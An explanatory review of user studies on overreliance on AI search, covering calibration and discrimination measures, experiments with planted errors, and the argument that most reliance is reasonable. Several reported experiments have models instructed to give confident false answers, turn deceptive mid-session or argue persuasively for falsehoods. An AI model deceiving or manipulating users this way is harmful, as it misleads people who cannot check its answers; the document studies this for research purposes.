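# Does users' confidence in AI search results track their accuracy? What user studies show about overreliance

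## What it means for confidence to track accuracy

AI search is any tool that uses artificial intelligence to rank, filter, retrieve or summarise material in answer to a query. The most familiar form is a ranked list of links, which leaves users to read the pages themselves. Search engines now also show a written summary above the links, and chatbots such as ChatGPT search the web and reply in a few paragraphs, usually with citations. Other tools take a picture as the query: an image search returns a product or the name of a plant, and a face-matching system compares a photograph with a database and returns the most similar faces, ranked by similarity.

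AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results, reach 2.5 billion people a month (Gülen, *Google says AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion monthly users*, 2026). AI Mode, Google's conversational search, has passed a billion monthly users, and Google has combined them into one search page (Google, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). Voice and images account for more than one in six US searches (Digital Watch, *Google says AI Mode surpasses one billion monthly users*, 2026).

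All of these tools are sometimes wrong, and a wrong result usually looks just like a right one. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), an audit of AI search answers that cite videos, points out that claims with no support in the cited source appear in the same assured tone and citation format as well-supported claims. To be less confident in the wrong results, users have to draw on prior knowledge, notice something odd in the answer, or check the claim themselves.

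### The basic experiment

Records of real use cannot show whether people have such doubts. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people question chatbots in everyday conversations, shows this limit: chat logs contain what users typed next, but mostly not what they believed or went on to do. Researchers therefore run experiments, most of which follow one plan. They pick questions with known answers, set the tool to be right on some and wrong on others, and record what each participant accepts, how sure the participant is, and whether he or she checks. The deliberately wrong results are called planted errors. Verification means checking a result against a source or a second search before accepting it.

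In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer shown from the start. For each participant, the chatbot was right on three questions, chosen at random, and wrong on the other three. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the planted error was Asian elephants. Participants could open a Google search with a button or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. They rated their confidence from 1 to 10 after each question, and completed a separate questionnaire about their trust in chatbots generally at the end.

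Other studies vary how often the AI is wrong and what kind of material they use. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, made 30% of the AI's answers wrong, whereas Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave some people an assistant that was wrong every time. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to judge skin lesions in 24 sets of images as benign or malignant, once unaided and once with an AI's advice.

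That before-and-after design is the usual one in research on AI advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found it in 20. The design lets researchers distinguish people whom the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. But it also makes the task less like search, because few people write down an answer before they look one up, and those who do may cling to it. The same review found that 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people or paid online workers, and that seven used a simulated AI instead of a working one. Participants in such studies have little to lose by answering wrongly, so their error rates may not apply to a person choosing a medicine.

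Some researchers measure confidence by asking participants how likely it is that the AI's answer is right. Others, including Yazan and colleagues, ask how sure participants are of their own final answer. The two measures are similar when participants accept the AI's answer, but participants who reject it may have low confidence in the AI's answer and high confidence in their own, so it matters which question the researchers asked.

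### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is how likely a user thinks it is that a particular answer is right. It can match accuracy in two quite different ways.

Calibration is the match between average confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a user is 80% sure, on average, of a set of answers, and 80% of them are right, calibration is perfect. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the confidence ratings into bins (say 0–20%, 20–40% and so on), take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The best score is zero. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) applied this measure to people reading chatbot answers.

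Discrimination, which psychologists also call metacognitive sensitivity, is the degree to which confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured it with the area under the curve, or AUC. Across all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, this is the share in which the right answer received the higher rating. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People who read the chatbots' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities that the language models had internally assigned to the same answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the comparison shows that they held usable information about which answers were doubtful and that little of it reached readers through the text.

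Calibration and discrimination can each exist without the other. If a tool is right nine times in ten and a user is 90% sure of every answer, the user is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the ratings don't show which answers are wrong. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) similarly compares two imaginary models to argue that perfectly calibrated confidence may carry no information about correctness. A user who is 60% sure of every right answer and 40% sure of every wrong one is badly calibrated, since the answers rated 60% are all correct, but anyone could use the ratings to pick out every error.

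The two failures also have different consequences and remedies. According to *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026), when an AI system reports a confidence score, poor calibration leads the reader to misinterpret it, while a complete lack of discrimination makes it worthless. Li and Steyvers (2025) note in *Beyond Accuracy* that an engineer can often repair calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but improving discrimination typically means changing the model or its training. Something similar probably holds for people. Telling users that they are ten points too sure may correct their average confidence, but they still won't know which answers to check, and discrimination matters most for that decision.

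### Acceptance, trust and two kinds of error

Overreliance is accepting an AI result that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Older research on aircraft and factory automation used the related terms "misuse" and "disuse", as in Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). Automation bias, a term from the same research, is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of searching or judging for oneself.

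Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists often relied on AI too little. When their own first diagnosis was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When they were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their diagnosis in 487 of 569 cases (86%). They made far more errors by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by an average of just one percentage point.

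Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the user accepts an answer. Trust is a general belief that a tool is reliable. Lee and See called it "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when there is uncertainty and something to lose. Confidence is how sure the user feels about a particular answer. Someone may have little trust in chatbots but feel confident in one reply because it fits a half-remembered fact, and rely on it in an essay.

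Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the usual definition of overreliance because it is based on how each choice turned out. If a tool is right 95% of the time on questions where the user would be guessing, the user does best to accept every answer, yet one acceptance in twenty will count as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the AI's, and compare how often the person goes with the AI to how often an ideally rational person with the same information would. Only a rate above the rational one is overreliance. Given how often the person follows the AI, any remaining loss of accuracy comes from following it on the wrong occasions, which they call discrimination loss.

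Their objection is sound, but the test requires the person's unaided answer and a model of what a rational person would do with it, and many search experiments have neither. The outcome-based definition is still the common one, and under it overreliance refers only to what happened, whether or not the user acted sensibly.

### How often the user ends up right

Four quantities connect acceptance to results. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy, *Ac* the share of right results that the user accepts, *Aw* the share of wrong results that the user accepts, and *r* the chance that a user who rejects a wrong result goes on to find the right answer. Then:

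**user accuracy = a × Ac + (1 − a) × (1 − Aw) × r**

The product *a × Ac* covers searches where the tool is right and the user accepts the result. The rest of the formula covers searches where the tool is wrong and the user rejects the result, then finds the right answer another way. In the formula, anyone who finally rejects a correct result is counted as ending up wrong. A user who doubts a correct result but returns to it after checking is counted as accepting it.

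Suppose a good tool is right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.90), and a fairly trusting user accepts 95% of its correct answers (*Ac* = 0.95) and 80% of its wrong ones (*Aw* = 0.80). After rejecting a wrong answer, the user finds the right one 70% of the time (*r* = 0.70). User accuracy is then 0.855 + 0.014 = 0.869, or 86.9%. The breakdown below covers a thousand searches and assumes that average confidence in the final answer is 90% where the tool is right and 88% where it is wrong.

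| | Tool right | Tool wrong | All searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Results the user accepts | 855 | 80 | 935 |
| Results the user rejects | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| User ends with the right answer | 855 | 14 | 869 |
| User accuracy | 95% | 14% | 86.9% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 88% | 89.8% |

The right-hand column shows a well-calibrated person, who is about 90% sure and right about 87% of the time. If all the ratings fall into a single bin from 80% to 100%, the expected calibration error is just under three points. The middle column shows someone who is 88% sure but right 14% of the time.

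There is almost no discrimination here. Li and Steyvers give a formula that converts the distance between two bell-shaped sets of ratings into an AUC. If the ratings scatter around 90 and 88 with a standard deviation of ten points, the AUC is about 0.56, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

If this user had accepted every result, accuracy would have been 90%, three points higher. By rejecting some results, the user corrected 14 searches but got 45 wrong that the tool had right. Even a 5% rate of rejecting right results causes many errors when right results are so common. If training halved the acceptance of wrong results, from 80% to 40%, and changed nothing else, accuracy where the tool errs would triple, from 14% to 42%. Overall accuracy would rise from 86.9% to 89.7%, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss.

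### What averages conceal

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants judged whether details that an AI had extracted from science articles were correct. One group could consult the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and another saw a second AI's explanation of the answer. Average accuracy was 85.7% with the whole article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation. Average confidence was 4.1, 4.2 and 4.2 out of 5, in the same order. The differences were not statistically significant for either measure, so the three kinds of help would look equivalent from the averages alone.

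But people with the explanations accepted 86.5% of the AI's answers, while people with the whole article accepted 71.5%. About 70% of the answers were right. Since rejecting a wrong answer was itself the correct response in this task (so *r* is 1), the averages imply that readers of the whole article accepted roughly a quarter of the wrong answers and readers of the explanations roughly 60%. Readers of the explanations also accepted nearly all the right answers, which offset about half of the resulting loss in average accuracy. Irons and colleagues confirmed directly that this group was much worse at catching errors.

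A combined score can also be misleading, because it can improve without users getting better at detecting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested AI advice drawn from more than one kind of input and found that adding written explanations raised the overall measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

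Opposite effects can also cancel out. Yazan and colleagues found that each standard deviation of extra trust in chatbots multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.7 when the chatbot was right and by about 0.7 when it was wrong. In the pooled data, trust seemed to make no difference. That result depends on the researchers' decision to make the chatbot wrong half the time. If it had been nearly always right, the more trusting participants would have been more accurate than the others.

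Average confidence can also mislead, because it can stay the same while accuracy falls sharply. Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) found this in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* when they replaced a truthful assistant with a deceptive one. Raees and Papangelis stress that simple rates of agreement with the AI are no better, since a high rate may mean blind acceptance or an excellent tool. Reporting acceptance, accuracy and confidence separately for right and wrong AI results addresses both problems. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and only 13 reported overreliance itself.

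Trust questionnaires are an even less direct measure of whether confidence tracks accuracy. People who report more trust tend to rely on AI more, but the link is loose. In the fact-checking experiment of *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how far people followed the AI. Sometimes reported trust does not match reliance at all. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, gave people an automated colour-identification aid whose reliability either rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. People's use of the aid followed its reliability, but their reported trust did not differ between the groups. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) called AI shallow, error-prone and weak at mathematics, yet relied on it heavily. A survey in which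 most people say they distrust AI answers is therefore poor evidence that they reject the wrong ones.

### Two views of the same behaviour

Researchers broadly agree that people accept many planted errors. They differ over what this says about ordinary use.

On one view, users' confidence does not track accuracy. Jones and colleagues provide some of the strongest support. Their assistants argued for an answer in conversation, and participants who learned the correct answer after each round soon adjusted, following reliable assistants 67% of the time and unreliable ones 21%. Participants who never learned it followed the unreliable assistants 48% of the time and the reliable ones 38%. People who look things up seldom find out afterwards whether the answer was right, so on this view they have little chance to learn when to doubt. Experiments on shopping and on video questions also support this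 view.

The opposing view is that most reliance on AI search is reasonable, because the tools are usually right, checking takes time, and a person who cannot tell good answers from bad may do best by accepting them, as the thousand searches above suggest. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake, and overrely less when those consequences are serious. An experiment that makes a third or a half of the answers wrong, with nothing at stake for participants, may be measuring a habit that is sensible in ordinary use but fails under those conditions.

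Much of the disagreement is about the values in the formula. If *a* is very high in real use, a large *Aw* does users little harm on average, though it may still do them serious harm on an important question. The defence is weaker if *a* is lower than users suppose, or if a quick check would have raised *r* with little effort. If people are even slightly less sure of wrong results than of right ones, their confidence can help them decide what to check.

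## The case that users are too sure of wrong AI results

The case rests on experiments on choosing cars, on news videos and on film trivia, in which people usually adopted the AI's wrong answers and their ratings showed little doubt. In all three, the researchers arranged for the errors to occur, so the results bear on *Aw*, the share of wrong results that users accept, but not on how often the tools are wrong in ordinary use.

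### Choosing cars with a language model

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 American online workers to imagine running an urban delivery service. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs, and the correct choice was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some participants used a conventional search engine, built on Bing, that returned links. Others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that replied in prose and gave no sources. Everyone had to search at least once before choosing.

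The first four tasks paired popular vehicles that the model handled well. The fifth, which was the same for everyone, involved the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The instructions defined cargo space as the space with the rear seats folded down, but GPT-3.5 tended to give the figure with the seats up, which made the better vehicle look like the worse one.

On the easy tasks, the group using the language model was correct 95.3% of the time and the group using ordinary search 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The language model group was also faster, taking an estimated 1.6 minutes per task against 3.4, and rated the experience higher, at 4.41 out of 5 against 3.10. But on the 4Runner task, 47% of the language model group chose correctly, compared with 93% of the ordinary search group. The sample was small and the margins of error are wide (34% to 61% and 76% to 98%), but they don't overlap.

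According to the search logs, 30 of the 51 people using the language model sent a single query on the last task. Twenty-three of them got a wrong reply, mostly after pasting in the question word for word, while the seven who got a right one tended to put the question in their own words. Ten people sent two queries, and four of them got wrong figures. The remaining 11 sent four or more queries and all got correct figures. Altogether, 27 people received a wrong answer and 24 a right one, and all 51 made the choice that the tool's answer favoured. In the formula, *Ac* and *Aw* were therefore both 100%, so the users were exactly as accurate as the tool. Those who avoided the error did so because of how they had phrased their queries. Nobody who received a wrong answer queried that vehicle or measurement again.

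After the last task, participants rated the reliability of the results they had seen. Both groups mostly gave 4 or 5 out of 5, with no detectable difference between them (p = 0.91). Spatharioti and colleagues take this to mean that people who saw false information were unaware of it. That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it. They covered all five tasks, the tool had done well on most of them, and nearly half of its users never saw the 4Runner error. The ratings also measured trust in the tool rather than confidence in one answer. The lack of any second query is better evidence, because anyone with real doubts could have asked again in a few seconds.

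The experiment, run in spring 2023, used a model that could not search the web. Some participants complained that they had no sources to check, a complaint that applies less to current search tools. Participants were also paid four dollars regardless of how well they chose. The researchers acknowledge that rewarding accuracy might have changed the overall amount of overreliance, but they expect the difference between the groups to hold. It seems that people would have checked if prompted, since coloured warnings on doubtful figures more than doubled accuracy in a second experiment.

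### Videos and an assistant that turned deceptive

Møller and colleagues used a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and asked for a confidence rating after every answer. Their 917 participants, from the United States and Britain, answered 8,253 questions about online videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. Each topic was one round of three videos and three questions. Some participants had videos of under a minute, and others had videos of one to five minutes. The questions were factual, such as the age of the man who arrived at the Louvre with a lift truck (37) or the number of runners who finished the 1904 Olympic marathon (14).

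A control group had only the videos. Other participants could also question a chat assistant that had access to the videos. The assistant was helpful throughout for some of them, but for the rest it was helpful for two rounds and then began giving false answers without warning.

The researchers made the deception hard to spot by telling the model to alter names, numbers and dates, refer to real moments in the videos, and never hedge. In the last round, about nine in ten of its replies contained false information.

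While the assistant was helpful, it raised accuracy by 3 to 7 percentage points among people who had watched the part of the video containing the answer, and by 27 to 35 points among people who had not. With the longer videos, people in the control group got 86% of answers right if they had watched the relevant part and about 50% if they had not, compared with 93% and 85% for people with the helpful assistant. People who missed that part but used the assistant therefore did about as well as people who watched it without help. The assistant also saved roughly 10% of participants' time on short videos and 25% on long ones.

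When the assistant turned deceptive, accuracy fell to around 20% on questions where participants had not watched the relevant part of the video, about 30 points below the control group's accuracy when they had not watched it either. When participants had watched it, accuracy was only 5 to 9 points below the control group's. Participants had skipped the relevant part for 45% of questions on short videos and 60% on long ones.

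Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition. People were slightly less sure when they had not watched the video, but having an assistant, truthful or deceptive, made almost no difference. Long videos lowered confidence, and access to an assistant offset this even in the round when its answers were false. A five-point rating is not a probability, so it can't give an exact calibration error, but an average of 4.5 is very hard to reconcile with being right one time in five.

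Participants chose what to watch, and people who skip a video may be more careless than others or may already know the answer. The 20% figure may partly reflect these differences. Comparing the whole randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. The deceptive assistant lowered accuracy in that comparison too, by more than any other factor in the analysis.

A minority of people apparently noticed something odd and checked the video. In the last round, participants with the deceptive assistant asked it and then watched the relevant part for 15.7% of questions on short videos and 13.8% on long ones, compared with 7.9% and 9.9% with the helpful assistant. The time savings also shrank, and on short videos they disappeared. But for 40% of questions on short videos and 51% on long ones, participants asked the deceptive assistant and never opened the video that held the answer.

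Møller and colleagues stress that these people had just had two rounds of good help. The assistant was right more than 90% of the time in those rounds, so it was sensible to rely on it. A tool that suddenly goes from being right nine times in ten to being wrong nine times in ten is closer to sabotage than to ordinary error. But users may meet a milder version of this change when a tool is excellent on one topic and poor on the next, and its answers sound the same on both.

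### Film questions and the loss of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline any question. The experiments gave a total of 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Details like these seldom appear in written text, so language models often invent them. The model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

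The researchers wanted the AI to be nearly always wrong, so that people would gain nothing by following it. When an AI is usually right, following it is sensible, and an experimenter cannot easily tell good judgement from bad.

In Experiment 1a, participants could send each question to the live model. About a tenth of those requests failed, so the later experiments used three stored answers per question, taken from the model's earlier replies. Experiment 2 added confidence ratings, and half the participants were paid for accuracy. Experiment 3 dropped the confidence ratings, in case they had encouraged guessing, and repeated the payment rule with every question. In Experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, like the summary at the top of a search results page.

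| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
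| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI available and no payment at stake, people almost stopped saying "I don't know". They attempted more questions but got fewer right, averaging 9.2% against 27.5% without AI. Bad guesses on questions they couldn't answer could not alone have caused that fall, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The 9.2% is close to the score expected from copying every answer shown, which is up to about 11% because two of the 18 stored answers, a mainly white uniform and a green turtle, overlapped with answers the researchers accepted as correct.

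Only Experiment 2 measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with AI when participants were not paid for accuracy, and 37.7 and 73.5 when they were. The paper's abstract describes confidence as nearly doubling, which fits the groups paid for accuracy, while its discussion describes a rise of about two and a half times, which fits the unpaid groups. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) gives the rise as 30% to 76%, which is more than double, alongside a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% in a different experiment. In Experiment 2, those answers fell from 17% to 1%.

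If the unpaid ratings are read as percentages, people with AI were much worse calibrated than people without it. Those without AI were about 30% sure and right 28% of the time, while those with AI were 76% sure and right 10% of the time. Some of the low confidence in the group without AI presumably came from people who had just written "I don't know". But even if all of them had rated their confidence at zero, the rest of that group would have averaged only about 36%. The experiment provides little evidence about discrimination, because the AI gave hardly any right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

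Paying participants for accuracy helped a little. They gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, on top of a basic fee of 30 pence. With this incentive, they consulted the AI less often, on 4.93 of six questions instead of 5.44 in Experiment 2 and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in Experiment 3. Those with AI available also got five to seven percentage points more answers right. They said "I don't know" about six points more often in Experiments 3 and 4, but there was no clear change in Experiment 2, where they read the payment rule only once. Even with the incentive, they declined far fewer questions than people without AI.

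Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on "I don't know", but none of the three experiments supported this. Payment and AI had largely separate effects. The confidence ratings may explain why payment did so little. Under this rule, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks the chance of being right is above 50%, and people with AI put theirs at around 74%, so answering made sense given what they believed. A reward makes people more careful, but it doesn't show them which answers are wrong. The researchers also didn't record whether people who overrode the AI had looked elsewhere, so the extra correct answers may reflect better use of memory or a quick web search.

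The claim that these results cannot reflect sensible delegation is too strong. Following the AI was a mistake in hindsight, but participants had no way of knowing how bad it was at these questions, and they may well have assumed that chatbots are good at questions about films. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the replies were often correct, though all three models got Monica's car wrong. The participants' level of confidence is harder to defend. Believing that chatbots are good on films might justify trying the AI's answer, but 76% confidence is high for an unsupported sentence about the colour of a cartoon turtle.

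### Why a wrong answer may raise no doubt

All three experiments rest on the idea that a fluent answer ends the search and removes the signals that would otherwise prompt doubt. Spatharioti and colleagues note that a conventional results page shows several sources side by side, which may agree or conflict, and names their publishers, some more trustworthy than others. A single paragraph of prose offers much less of this. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers people's threshold for deciding that they know enough to reply. They point out that people normally move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, and normally become less confident when advice contradicts their hunch. Their participants instead relied heavily on the advice and became more confident when it contradicted their hunch.

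Their comparison group had no search engine, however, so the film experiments cannot show that AI answers are worse in this respect than any other thing a person might look up. Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, provide that comparison. Their 261 participants each searched the live web to answer one of three health questions, for example whether traction helps low back pain. Some saw ten ordinary links. Others saw the links with an AI summary above them, and the researchers had instructed the model to give the wrong answer if anyone asked the question directly. (A further group also had a chatbot that coached them in judging sources.)

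With links alone, 65.9% of people answered correctly, compared with 43.2% when the false summary appeared above the links. The share who opened at least one result fell from 85.2% to 64.2%. Average confidence was about the same, at 5.33 out of 7 with links alone and 5.27 with the summary. Across the whole experiment, 62% of people who opened a result answered correctly, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Part of that gap may be due to differences between people who click and people who don't. Each participant answered only one question, so the experiment can compare groups but can't show how any one person's confidence varied.

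It also leaves open whether the answer's fluency matters or whether any prominently placed answer would have had the same effect. Jones and colleagues tested something close to this. They took the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and had an AI support the wrong answer. The AI argued for that answer in conversation with some students and showed others only a one-line message stating it. After the conversation, 42% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 17% after the one-line message. A prominent answer therefore had some effect by itself, but adding a supporting argument more than doubled the share of students who switched.

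Talking with an AI can also raise confidence without improving accuracy. In another of their experiments, the final question was one the student had felt especially unsure about. After conversations averaging little more than a minute, students' average confidence on that question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers went from 51% to 47%. This is an extreme case, since the researchers had told the model to be as persuasive as possible and had picked questions on which students did no better than chance. A search tool isn't told to be as persuasive as possible, but it does give reasons for its answers, right or wrong.

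Students who never learned the correct answers also did not become more doubtful with repeated use. After the assistant had been wrong four times in a row, it still persuaded 89% of them on the fifth question.

The students could sometimes recognize bad arguments, though. On the first question of the session, which they had usually answered very confidently, an assistant that disagreed with them persuaded 84% when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. On the questions they had been least sure about, true and false arguments worked equally well. The students seem to have used what they already knew to spot false arguments, but people mostly use search tools to look up things they don't already know.

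## The case that most reliance on AI search is reasonable

The opposing view is that it is reasonable to accept a mostly accurate tool's answers without checking each one, even though a few will be wrong. Few people verify dictionary definitions or train timetables either.

### Overreliance as a choice

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance results from a "strategic choice" rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. Their account comes from behavioural economics. A person who receives an AI's answer can do the task alone, verify the answer or simply accept it. Each option takes some time and effort and has some chance of being right. People weigh these, largely without noticing, and choose the option that seems to offer the best trade-off. This would explain why people who accept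 an AI's suggestions elsewhere rarely send its automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

If the account is right, people should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or when a right answer pays more. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five studies with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. The mazes measured 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze as well. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

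When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium mazes than in easy ones. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in easy or medium mazes, although the researchers had expected it to help in the medium ones. It reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes, where it saved the most work. A route written out in words ("left, up, right") helped less than a highlighted one. When the highlighted route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version. In another study using the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent.

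In the last study, participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for solving it with both the suggestion and its route. They gave up about 17 more credits for the route in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted route than for a written one.

A fixed tendency to obey machines would not produce this pattern. But people can check the answer to a maze against the maze itself, and they usually can't check search results that way. Someone who doubts a figure for a car's cargo space has to find another source and decide whether to believe it. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their task had low stakes and that real AI systems don't give such perfect explanations.

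### When a check is worth making

A simple inequality expresses the same reasoning for search. Let *p* be the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* the chance that checking finds the error, *L* the loss from acting on the error, and *c* the cost of checking, including the user's time. Checking pays when:

**p × d × L > c**

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a shopper £10. Checking the answer takes three minutes, worth 60p at £12 an hour, and catches half of all errors. If the tool is wrong one time in ten, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.5 × £10, or 50p, so the shopper should accept the answer without checking. If the tool is wrong half the time, a check saves an average of £2.50, so the shopper should make it. The break-even point is an error rate of 12%. If a mistake would cost £1,000, the break-even rate falls to 0.12%, so even a very accurate tool would need checking.

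Checking can also lead someone to abandon a right answer. If the shopper abandons 2% of the right answers they check, the break-even error rate rises from 12% to about 15%. However, the rule counts only the user's own loss, and someone who shares a wrong answer may cause other people a greater loss.

By this rule, participants in many online studies have almost no reason to check. If the bonus is one cent and the AI is wrong one time in five, even a perfect check is worth only a fifth of a cent, or 0.6 seconds of work at the usual pay in the maze studies ($4 for 20 minutes). With the 50-cent bonus, it is worth 30 seconds. Yazan and colleagues paid participants 10p for each question they answered. Even if only right answers had earned the money, a perfect check of a chatbot that was wrong half the time would have been worth 5p, or 20 seconds at £9 an hour. In the car experiment by Spatharioti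 and colleagues, participants received the same fee whatever they chose, so *L* was zero.

Low rates of checking in such studies are therefore weak evidence of what people do when their own money or health is at risk. But people don't work only for the bonus. Some participants in the maze studies enjoyed the puzzles, and for each of Yazan and colleagues' questions, more than 60% of people opened at least one other source. In the car experiment, nearly everyone in the ordinary search group chose correctly on the hard task even though they were paid a flat fee. Presumably a page of links let them consult a second source with almost no effort, which lowered *c*.

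### The value of checking the right answers

The example so far gives every answer the same risk of being wrong. In practice, some answers are much more doubtful than others, which changes the result. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong and the costs are the same as before. Eight of the errors are among 20 answers that look doubtful, and the other two are among the remaining 80.

| Policy | Cost of checking | Expected loss from errors | Total |
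|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | £0 | £100 | £100 |
| Check everything | £60 | £50 | £110 |
| Check 20 answers at random | £12 | £90 | £102 |
| Check the 20 doubtful answers | £12 | £60 | £72 |

Defenders of reliance are right that users do better overall by accepting every answer than by checking every answer. Users who can pick out the doubtful answers and check only those do much better still, but users who check the same number at random do slightly worse than those who never check.

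The decision-theoretic measure developed by Guo and colleagues, which counts only the cases where the person and the AI disagree, separates relying on AI at the wrong rate from relying on it in the wrong cases. It uses four scores:

- *R₀*, the score from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better on average
- *R*, the score of a perfectly rational person who uses all the available information to choose case by case
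- *Rᵐ*, the best score that a rational person could get while following the AI exactly as often as the participant did
- *B*, the participant's actual score

The most that good judgement can add is *R − R₀*, and both losses are fractions of it:

**reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)**

**discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)**

Suppose someone disagrees with an AI on 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. On 60 questions about recent events, the AI is right 50 times. On 40 questions about the person's own trade, it is right only 10 times. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers (*R₀*). Following it on recent events and ignoring it on the trade gives 80 (*R*). Suppose the person follows the AI 65 times, 45 on recent events and 20 on the trade, and gets 60 right (*B*). A rational person who had to follow it 65 times would get 77.5 (*Rᵐ*). Reliance loss is then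 2.5/20, or 12.5%, and discrimination loss is 17.5/20, or 87.5%. This person follows the AI close to the right number of times, but so often on the wrong questions that they do no better than if they had always followed it.

Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as they were. Participants followed it too often, as the original researchers had suspected, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfectly rational person would have gained little by using their own judgement. Nearly every group of participants would have scored higher by always following it.

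The benchmark is demanding because, when every question is different, the researchers' main method in effect gives the rational person hindsight about which answer was right, which makes discrimination loss look larger. The researchers report that their conclusions held under a more cautious method that grouped similar cases. Discrimination loss can also arise because people misjudge themselves rather than the AI. Still, the reanalysis suggests that urging people to trust AI less in general would recover little of the lost accuracy.

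### Comparisons with ordinary search

In most direct comparisons, people using real AI tools do about as well as people using a search engine, or better. We would expect them to do clearly worse if accepting AI answers were as harmful in ordinary use as it is when researchers plant errors.

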